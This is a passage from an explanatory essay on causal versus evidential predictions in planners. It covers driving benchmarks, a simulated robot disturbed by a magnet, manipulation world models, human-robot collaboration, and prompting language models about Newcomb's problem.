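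Distelzweig and colleagues report the best results so far on nuPlan and interPlan, two benchmarks in which a planner drives in simulation and must deal with the results of its own moves. The gains were largest in highly interactive scenes. They note that, until then, the strongest nuPlan planners that took other vehicles into account assumed those vehicles would keep their current speed. They attribute the weak results of more sophisticated planners to other design choices, not to confounding. A simulator can expose the 97% error only if its drivers have something like a hidden willingness to yield, so a planner could score well and still mishandle the junction.

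In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the general problem a "prediction-intervention mismatch". They argue that claims about actions nobody took need explicit causal assumptions, supported by experiments or interactive simulation where possible. Their paper is a perspective piece and contains no measurements of the mismatch.

A persistent correlation could arise on the road if two cars with the same software met at a narrow gap and saw mirror-image scenes. If one car's search selected "enter", so would the other's. A model trained on human drivers would predict that the other car yields 97% of the time, but the other car would never yield when the first one entered. An evidential agent that knew about the shared software would wait. If a causal agent was confident that the other car would wait, it would enter, and so would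 its copy. Recordings of human drivers contain no such encounters, so a planner can't learn the evidential answer from them.

### A robot next to a magnet

In *CAR-DESPOT*, Cannizzaro and Kunze (2023) compare the two kinds of prediction inside the same search program. Their simulated robot has to travel up the left side of a small grid to inspect a piece of equipment. Near the end of the route, a magnet disturbs the robot's sense of direction. It shifts the robot's heading 90 degrees to the left 10% of the time and 90 degrees to the right another 10%, and the robot can't detect the shift.

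The magnet also affects the robot's reflexes. With no heading error, the robot's reflex is to go up only 5% of the time. With an error in either direction, it is 85%. In data produced by these reflexes, going up is therefore evidence of an error:

```
P(no error)       =  0.8
P(no error | up)  =  0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.85)  =  0.19
```

The robot also drifts sideways occasionally. With this drift included, the researchers' learned model puts the probability that the robot moves up at 0.1914 when its reflex was to go up, and at 0.7229 when the action is set from outside. Here the ordinary prediction makes a good action look bad, which is the reverse of the error at the junction.

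Cannizzaro and Kunze ran an existing tree-search planner with each set of probabilities, 100 times per condition. With their learned model, the planner took the short route past the magnet in every run when it used interventional probabilities, but usually took a longer route around it when it used observational ones.

| | Learned model | True model |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, observational | 0.74 ± 7.73 | 10.81 ± 8.53 |
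| Average reward, interventional | 21.93 ± 9.21 | 15.54 ± 9.34 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. The difference with the true model is well within the noise, and the larger difference with the learned model is less than two standard errors. With the learned model, the robot reached the goal in 53 runs using interventional predictions and in 42 using observational ones. The evidence that the predictions changed the robot's behaviour is much clearer in its choice of route than in its rewards.

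The correction also depended on privileged data, since Cannizzaro and Kunze assume that a survey team can measure the magnet's effect before the robot works alone. Their planner was far too slow for practical use, needing 150 seconds of search per move on a grid with 12 positions.

They mention a further improvement, closer to the tickle defence, in which the robot treats its own reflex as information. If its reflex is to go left or right, which happens 74% of the time, the probability that there is no heading error is 97%. If its reflex is to go up, it is 19%. The robot can note the reflex, update its beliefs, and only then compare candidate actions, using the same beliefs for each. This is compatible with CDT, because the reflex is already part of the history when the search begins. The interventional planner that ignores the reflex loses this information.

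### Robots that push, grasp and share a table

Robots that handle objects usually lack some information that matters, such as an object's weight, but this doesn't by itself cause confounding. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, prove that the weight can stay hidden as long as the recorded history contains everything the behaviour policy used and the data include the action in question.

Suppose a box is equally likely to be light or heavy, and an operator uses only the recorded camera images to decide how hard to push it. If the images don't reveal the weight, a hard push isn't evidence of it, and a model trained on the records correctly averages over both weights. But if the operator can feel the box through the controls and pushes heavy boxes harder, a hard push is evidence of a heavy box, and the model would underestimate how far a hard push moves a box of unknown weight. Explicit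 causal structure may help even when nothing is confounded. According to *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), the benefit should be greatest when data are scarce or the planner considers unfamiliar actions.

Yang and colleagues want their model to go beyond interventional averages. At the junction, even a perfect experiment would show only that 60% of drivers yield if the car waits and 80% if it enters. Entering might cause 20% of drivers to yield and stop none from yielding, or it might cause 40% to yield and stop a different 20%. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, but CDT doesn't require it to, because entering has the same expected utility in both.

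A simulator can run the same saved state forward under two actions, which gives a comparison that recordings don't contain. Resani and Shi's method does this and adds a training term for the difference between the two outcomes. They tested it against a control network that received the same simulated data but was trained without that term. In one test from images, the term reduced the error in the predicted physical effects of actions by 13.5%. The control had also seen the results of both actions, so this gain comes from better use of interventional data and not from removing a confounder. A network trained from scratch this way predicted ordinary outcomes less accurately, but fine-tuning an existing network avoided this problem.

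A model may also learn to largely ignore the action. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) attributes this to visual inertia, meaning that a model can often predict the next image well from previous images alone.

Pandya, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction*, avoid the problem by writing the causal structure by hand. Their robot shares a workspace with a person and has to decide which goal to move towards. It first estimates the goal that the person had in mind, g, and then predicts the goal that the person will end up choosing, g′, if the robot goes for r:

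```
P(g′ | history, r)  =  Σ_g  P(g | history)  ·  P(g′ | g, history, r)
```

The robot's candidate goal doesn't affect the weights on g, so a planner using this formula computes a causal sum. The second factor represents the robot's influence. Pandya and colleagues specify it with a simple rule that people prefer nearby goals, avoid the robot's goal, and tend to stick to their own. At the junction, g would be the other driver's willingness, and the formula would give the interventional figures of 60% or 80% if the rule for the robot's influence was right.

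### Asking a language model what would happen

An engineer can also use a language model as the predictor. The loop inserts each candidate action into a written description of the situation, prompts the model to predict what happens next, and scores the prediction. The hand-written part is the same as before, but the engineer now has to decide how to word the prompt.

The wording can determine which probability the model should report. Suppose it has learned the results of the 10,000 people who played Newcomb's problem, and the engineer tries two versions of the prompt:

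```
"A player took only the opaque box. How likely is it that the box was full?"

"After the predictor had filled the boxes, a coin toss that it could not
 foresee made a player take only the opaque box. How likely is it that
 the box was full?"
```

Accurate answers would be 90% and 50%. The loop takes one box with the first wording and both with the second, since the probability of a full box is then 50% whichever action the coin selects. The same language model could therefore lead to either choice, and the prompt determines which, as the extra `update` line did in the planner with an explicit belief state.

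Real language models are also trained on many arguments about Newcomb's problem, including some for taking both boxes. Their predictions might depend on whether a prompt resembles a story about someone who got rich or a philosopher's defence of CDT. A test of the planner should therefore record the probability that the model gives for each candidate action. Asking the model which action it recommends would test which decision theory its answers favour, and the loop never uses those answers.

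The test should also vary whether the box was filled according to an accurate forecast of the planner or a coin toss, as in the earlier comparison. A model that still links one-boxing to a full box when a coin toss decided the contents is reproducing a correlation from its training text that doesn't hold here. The driving and magnet experiments have no equivalent of the accurate forecast, because nobody in them predicts what the planner will choose.
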